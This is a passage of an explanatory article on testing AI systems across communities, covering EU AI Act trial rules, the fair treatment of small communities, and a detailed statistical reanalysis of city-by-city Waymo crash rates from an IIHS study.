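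FRAME would recreate the working conditions of those settings in a shared online environment rather than visit them, partly to avoid handling organisations' private data. A nurse using imitation hospital software at home has no colleague to ask and no patient waiting, so the panel might miss the shortcuts nurses take on a busy ward. Sponsors would not control the methods, analysis or publication, but they would pay for the targeted trials, so settings without a wealthy sponsor may have to wait. The panels could still help a company decide which communities to visit in person.

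### The European Union's rules

In the European Union, the law sets some of the conditions of access. Article 60 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers real-world tests of certain high-risk systems before they go on sale, including systems used for hiring, education and the triage of emergency patients. A robot that only checks patients in is probably not covered, but one that decided which emergency patients should go first would be.

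The company must submit a test plan to the authority in each country where it wants to test. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules that out. The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months, and can be extended once for six more. Participants must generally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

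These rules protect people, but they also affect the sample. Participants must consent, so they are all volunteers, and the time limit means a trial could miss a harm that takes two years to develop. The Act is less clear about bystanders because it defines the subject of a test as a person who participates in it. A passer-by recorded by a robot's camera may not count as a subject, though data protection law still applies to the recording.

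Under Article 10(4), the data that companies use to train and test high-risk systems must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to work, as far as its purpose requires. A company that tests a hiring tool only on Dutch applications would struggle to show that its data meet this requirement for Portugal. But the article is about data sets and doesn't require a field test in every community.

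Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 10(4). The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. A company planning a trial should read the amended version of Article 60 instead of the 2024 wording.

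### What small communities give and get

A sample drawn in proportion to population can include too few people from a small community to study. Suppose a company tests a chatbot with 2,000 people, and a minority language group makes up 1% of the chatbot's users. A proportional sample would include 20 people from that group. If half of them get a wrong answer, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points.

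Random samples of online text have the same problem, as with the program for detecting Portuguese hate speech. Bergman and colleagues add that the few examples from a minority group may not cover the range of what its members say, and that online text comes mostly from wealthier people with internet access. Even a larger web sample could therefore leave out the group's poorer members.

The company can recruit 200 members of the language group instead of 20, which narrows the margin to about 7 points. Each member then counts a tenth as much in the overall average as they otherwise would. But if only 1,000 people in the area speak the language, a fifth of them become test subjects, who give up their time and put up with the errors. It may also be hard to keep them anonymous, because a detail such as owning the only bakery can identify someone.

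They may also get nothing in return. After the trial, the company could decide that 1,000 speakers are too small a market, fix only the problems that also affect the majority language, and leave. Bergman and colleagues warn that a simplistic pursuit of inclusion can lead to exploitation.

The company should therefore settle the terms before it recruits anyone. It can pay people properly, let the community stop the trial, and promise to report the results in the community's language. It should also say whether it intends to offer the finished product there, and at what price. If it has no such plans, it should look for another way to test the feature, or ask whether the community wants to take part anyway. Some communities will refuse, and the company must then leave them out of its claims.

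## Reading the results across sites

Those who publish trials from several communities usually combine the results into a single figure, which can hide large differences between communities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, published an example in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was 68% lower overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 4% higher, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

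### Sixty-four crashes in four cities

The study is deployment observation with a comparison group. Its main difficulty was that federal rules required companies to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers often don't report much worse crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents. They dropped incidents that occurred off public roads or under manual driving, or that involved no real crash, which left 736 they could judge.

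They then read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 incidents, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with nobody driving. For human drivers, the team used police-reported crashes and official mileage from the same urban areas and years, leaving out motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

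Of the 64 crashes, 25 were definite and 39 were only "maybe". Counting them all was the cautious choice. It put Waymo's rate 68% below the human rate, while with only the definite crashes it would have been 88% below.

The paper's counts for each city are enough to calculate how many crashes human drivers would have had over Waymo's miles, and how uncertain each comparison is. The intervals below treat the human rates as exact because they come from tens of thousands of crashes.

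| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the local human rate | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.34) |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.96) |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.63) |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.04 (0.13 to 3.7) |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 192 | 0.33 (0.26 to 0.43) |

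### How the average depends on where the cars drove

Phoenix supplied 56% of Waymo's miles, so the pooled figure mostly reflects Phoenix. If Waymo had swapped its Phoenix and San Francisco mileage and each city's crash rate had stayed the same, the overall reduction would have been 58% instead of 67%. With equal mileage in all four cities, it would have been 49%, although much of that drop comes from Austin's two crashes.

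The table gives a reduction of 67% and the paper 68% because they weight the cities' human crash rates differently. The table applies each city's human rate to the miles Waymo drove there. The paper divides all the human crashes by all the human miles, and only 12% of those miles were in San Francisco, compared with 32% of Waymo's. The two methods agree closely here, but they can differ a lot. A company that drove only in San Francisco, and whose cars crashed as often as human drivers there, would have a rate 41% below that of human drivers in all four cities combined.

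Readers should therefore ask for each site's results and the number of events they are based on. San Francisco is the more interesting case, but percentages alone would make Austin look like the exception that needs explaining.

### Chance

Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin. Human drivers would have averaged 1.9 crashes over that distance, and Waymo had 2. One fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate instead of 4% above it. Even if Waymo's true rate in Austin were 68% below the human rate, it would have had about a 13% chance of two or more crashes.

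Later data also suggest that Austin's figure, which was based on two crashes, was mostly due to chance rather than to the city's roads. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The two figures count different kinds of crashes, and the software has changed, so this doesn't prove that the cars were already safer than people in 2024.

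San Francisco's ratio of 0.65 is 2.7 times that of Phoenix, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.6. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the cities, though the cause need not be the driving.

### What reaches the police

The human crash rate depends on which crashes the police record. The legal threshold for reporting damage was $300 in Arizona, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. The lower threshold probably adds minor crashes to Phoenix's human total. It would add few to Waymo's, because the researchers judged Waymo's crashes by the same standard everywhere.

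California may have the opposite problem, because police data there systematically miss crashes that cause only property damage (Waymo, 2025). Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* also suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain San Francisco's figure.

The counts in the IIHS paper support that suspicion. Someone was hurt in 53% of the recorded crashes involving human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Yet the two areas had almost the same rate of crashes with injuries or deaths, at 1.28 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.36 in Phoenix. The rate of crashes without injuries was 1.1 per million miles in San Francisco and 3.3 in Phoenix. It seems more likely that many minor crashes in San Francisco are never reported to the police than that fewer happen there.

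If San Francisco recorded as many minor crashes per injury crash as Phoenix does, its human crash rate would rise from 2.4 to about 4.4 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 64% instead of 35%. With the ratio from Los Angeles, which is in the same state, the reduction would be 47%. Differences in reporting could therefore explain much of the gap, and perhaps nearly all of it.

Looking only at injury crashes avoids some of this problem. Waymo's rate was 82% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 78% lower in Los Angeles and 76% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it had no injury crashes, and at the human rate it would have had 0.8. The cities look alike on this measure, but Waymo had only seven injury crashes in Phoenix, five in San Francisco and two in Los Angeles, and such small counts could easily hide a real difference. Waymo's cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer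 people to injure. This lowers the injury rate in every city, and would distort the comparison between cities if the share of empty trips varied.

Official mileage is another weak point. Recorded human mileage rose by 29% in the San Francisco area in 2024 and fell by 18% in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the states report mileage, though they found it did not alter their conclusions. Leaving out the 2024 human figures would raise San Francisco's reduction from 35% to 41%.

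### Differences between the cities themselves

Some of the spread probably does come from the cities. In 53 of Waymo's 64 crashes, its car was not the one that struck the other road user. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often, and the uncertainty range for that estimate includes no reduction. A company can improve its software but not other people's driving, which varies from place to place.

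Crash rates also vary within an urban area and are generally higher in dense districts. The IIHS human figures for San Francisco cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself. The human rate was therefore probably too low for the streets Waymo's cars used.

Waymo's own comparison uses county records and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the crash figures for human drivers to account for unreported injury crashes. In its results through June 2026, the cities rank in a very different order.

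| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

San Francisco has the smallest reduction of the three larger samples in the IIHS study but the largest reduction of any city in Waymo's. The cars' rates vary fairly little from city to city, while the human rates differ by a factor of more than three. Most of the variation in the percentage reductions therefore comes from the human rates, including how each team measured them.

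### Predicting a fifth city

The pooled interval, from 0.26 to 0.43, covers only the uncertainty in the crash counts from the four cities, as if they were the only places of interest. It therefore doesn't show what would happen in another city that is considering driverless taxis.

A random-effects analysis treats them instead as a sample from a larger group of cities, each with its own true ratio. It estimates the average of those ratios and how widely they vary. The calculation has four steps:

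- Take the natural logarithm of each city's ratio, so that half the human rate and twice the human rate are equally far from no difference.
- Work out how much each logarithm could vary by chance. Its variance is roughly 1 divided by the number of Waymo crashes, so it is 1/31 for Phoenix and 1/2 for Austin.
- Estimate the extra variance between cities, written τ². If chance were the only cause, the squared distances of the four cities from their average, each multiplied by its crash count, would add up to about 3. They add up to 16.6, which corresponds to a τ² of 0.35 by the most common simple method.
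- Average the cities again, giving each a weight of 1/(1/crashes + τ²).

Phoenix dominates a simple pooled estimate because it has the most miles. In the random-effects average, Phoenix and San Francisco each get 31% of the weight, Los Angeles gets 23% and Austin 14%. Phoenix's weight can't grow much with more driving there, because those miles would provide little information about other cities. The average log ratio is −0.87, which is a ratio of 0.42, or 58% fewer crashes than human drivers.

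The standard error of this average is 0.35. With only four cities, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval runs from −0.87 − 3.18 × 0.35 to −0.87 + 3.18 × 0.35, which converts to ratios from 0.14 to 1.27. The average over all such cities could be anywhere from 86% below the human rate to 27% above it.

A prediction interval is wider because one new city can differ from the average. It adds the variance between cities (0.35) to the squared standard error (0.12), and the square root of the sum is about 0.69. Multiplying by 3.18 again gives a range of ratios from 0.05 to 3.7. A fifth city could therefore have anywhere from 95% fewer crashes than with human drivers to almost four times as many. Another common convention uses a multiplier of 4.3 and gives a wider range, from 0.02 to 8.

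The interval is so wide mainly because four cities give very little information about how cities vary, and the approximation is rough for Austin's two crashes. It therefore doesn't justify concluding that driverless taxis might well quadruple a city's crashes. The estimate of τ² also includes differences in police reporting, so the interval describes the ratio that a similar study might publish for a fifth city, not exactly how safely the cars would drive there.

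More miles in the same places would not settle how a system will perform in a new one. The same calculation on Waymo's five cities, with 271 million miles and about 180 injury crashes, gives an average of 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (confidence interval 58% to 92%). But the prediction interval for a sixth city still runs from 97% fewer to 22% more.

It is better to use those figures to predict the cars' own injury rate in a sixth city. That rate is fairly similar across the five cities, so the prediction interval is much narrower, from about 0.43 to 1.06 per million miles. If human drivers in the sixth city have 3 injury crashes per million miles, measured by Waymo's method, the predicted reduction is between 65% and 86%. The sixth city would have to resemble the other five, and five is a small number, but knowing its human crash rate removes much of the uncertainty.

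The human crash rate matters even more when comparing deaths. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), human drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on ordinary streets 8.4 times as often per mile as those in Boston. If a self-driving car matched the Boston drivers' rate in both cities, its makers could truthfully advertise either no improvement over human drivers or 88% fewer fatal crashes per mile, depending on which city they used.

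### Matching streets and hours

The IIHS study compares Waymo's cars with human drivers across all hours of the day, but people take taxis at night more often than they commute at night. About 41% of Waymo's crashes in the study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles by day and 8 at night, and do 5% of their driving at night. Their overall rate is 2.3. A taxi fleet that does 20% of its driving at night and also has 2.3 crashes per million miles looks no safer. But human drivers who did 20% of their driving at night would have 3.2, so the fleet's crash rate is 28% lower than theirs would be under the same conditions.

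Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo made this adjustment with real traffic data in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. They combined crash records from four counties with detailed traffic volumes to calculate human crash rates by hour and day. Between midnight and 4 a.m., the rates were 2 to 5 times the overall average on weekdays and up to 6 times at weekends. Only 1.5% of human driving happens in those hours, so the higher risk barely shows in an overall average.

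Human drivers with the same mix of driving locations and times as Waymo's fleet would have crashed at 1.41 to 1.71 times the rate of human drivers in general, depending on the kind of crash. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than these matched drivers would have had (95% interval: 77% to 88%). Waymo estimates the difference at 359 crashes, more than half of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

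Waymo stands to gain from this result, but a peer-reviewed journal has accepted the study, and others can repeat much of the work because the company publishes its crash reports and mileage. The adjustment makes sense in principle and suggests that the simpler IIHS comparison understates the benefit.

Even after matching by hour, evaluators still have to choose which human drivers to compare the cars with. Many people driving at 2 a.m. are drunk or exhausted. They are the right comparison if the taxi replaces a trip that one of them would have driven, but a poor one for a sober commuter deciding whether to take a driverless taxi to work.

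### Reweighting to the target communities

Scanlon and colleagues adjusted the figures for human drivers to match the places where the cars had driven. A company planning an expansion needs to adjust its own results for the areas it plans to enter.

Suppose a company expects to drive half its miles in cities like San Francisco, 30% in cities like Phoenix and 20% in cities like Los Angeles. (These shares are invented.) At the rates in the IIHS study, its cars would have 0.5 × 1.56 + 0.3 × 1.10 + 0.2 × 1.16 = 1.34 crashes per million miles. Human drivers with the same mix would have 3.39. The expected reduction is 60%, compared with the published 68%.

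Reweighting works only if each new city resembles the city used to represent it. Adjusting for recorded features can even make a prediction worse, as it did with Opower's energy-saving letters. Reweighting can also give a small sample a lot of influence. If half the planned miles were in cities like Austin, half the weight in the estimate would go to a result based on two crashes.

Weighting can't correct for a kind of community that the trial never sampled. None of Waymo's five cities gets much snow, so the crash figures for its cars and for human drivers don't cover winters like Minneapolis's. Suppose 20% of the company's planned miles are in snowy cities, where human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles. If the cars crash there as often as people do, the overall reduction falls from 60% to 47%. If they crash twice as often, it falls to 24%. The existing data can't show which figure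 is closer, because they include no crash rate for snow.

Leaving out the snowy cities and rescaling the other weights to 100% would assume that the cars do as well in snow as they do elsewhere, which the company still needs to find out. It would be more honest to limit the estimate to the 80% of miles with comparable data and publish the range of possible results for the rest.

### Wording the claim

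Field tests can support four kinds of claim, and each calls for different wording. The IIHS study provides examples of all four.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common overstatement | Wording the evidence would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is possible | One well-documented case | "The test had no fatal crashes, so the cars don't cause them." | "Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, which is too few to show whether the risk is lower." |
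| It happens this often across the target communities | A suitable sample of communities, with counts of events and opportunities | "Driverless cars have 1.3 crashes per million miles." | "Waymo's driverless cars had 1.3 police-reportable crashes per million miles in four cities. City rates ran from 1.1 to 3.6, the highest based on two crashes." |
| The system does better than an alternative | A comparison in the same places, with the same definition of the outcome | "Driverless cars are safer than people." | "On ordinary streets in four cities, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers." |
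| The result will hold in a new community | Local evidence, or a prediction interval from many similar places | "Crashes will fall by 68% here too." | "Four cities are too few to predict the reduction here, so a local trial should come first." |

Human drivers in the study had 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about 1.1 over the 50 million miles Waymo drove. Cars with the same rate would have a 33% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

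Claims also tend to get broader as other people repeat them. Teoh and colleagues state that their results apply only to the vehicles they studied, and the president of IIHS said that the cars were safer "on a limited scale". Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* calls the study some of the strongest evidence yet that "driverless vehicles can outperform human drivers". The word "can" makes this defensible, since one company's cars are enough to show that something is possible. Without it, the claim would also cover companies that don't publish their mileage. Cruise's driverless cars, for example, had 41 police-reportable crashes in the same data, but nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate.

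### Checking a trial report

A reader can often spot an unrepresentative trial without seeing the raw data. Five omissions are worth looking for:

- The report gives only pooled results. The IIHS paper lists crashes and miles for every city, which is how a reader can discover that San Francisco differs from Phoenix. A report that gives only an average may be hiding a site where the system failed.
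- It doesn't list the sites that refused or that the company rejected. Without that list, nobody can judge the site-selection bias. Waymo chose its own cities, so even a perfect analysis of them describes places where the company was ready to operate.
- It counts units or interactions as if they were communities. "Fifty million miles" sounds like a huge sample, but it came from four cities, and the design effect limits what more miles in those cities can add.
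- It doesn't give software versions. Waymo combines its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. That is a reasonable trade, but 80% of the miles in the IIHS study are from 2024, so the results say little about earlier versions and nothing about later ones.
- It doesn't explain how local people could report a problem. Crash rates leave out illegal passes of school buses, and Streetsblog adds blocked emergency vehicles and cars parked in bicycle lanes. A resident who sees one of these needs somewhere to report it, and the trial needs to count the report.

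One omission doesn't make a result false. For example, a small company may have run a careful trial but lost its list of refusals. The reader should ask for the missing information and, if nobody can supply it, apply the result only to the sites that took part.

### When to test again

A company should run a fresh test when a new town differs from all the earlier sites in something that could change the result, but it doesn't need to repeat its whole trial in every town. Waymo would have good reason to test again in a city with snow, or in one where most trips use motorways, which the IIHS study left out. For the check-in robot, the reason might be a new language, a different kind of identity card, or a law about who may see a patient's record.

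If the company has replaced the software, sensors or remote staff since the last trial, the old results are for a different system. A small update may need only a laboratory check, but a change to how the car behaves around pedestrians should be tested on the street again. A new test is also necessary where the local alternative is unusually good, because a robot that shortens the wait at a clinic with a slow reception desk may lengthen it at a clinic with a fast one.

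The new test can focus on what has changed. A car maker entering a snowy city could start on a closed track in winter, then put a few cars on the road with safety drivers, and remove the drivers only if the results are good. It should make sure someone local is keeping records before the first car arrives.

Even when a town looks familiar, the company should decide in advance what result would make it stop and investigate. Suppose human drivers there have 4 crashes per million miles, and the company expects its cars to have 68% fewer. Over the first 2 million miles, it should see about 2.6 crashes. If its estimate is right, there is less than a 5% chance of seeing six or more. If its cars are no better than the local drivers, the chance is 81%. Six crashes would therefore be a sensible point to pause the expansion and find out what is different about the town. A single serious injury should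 prompt an investigation straight away, whatever the count.
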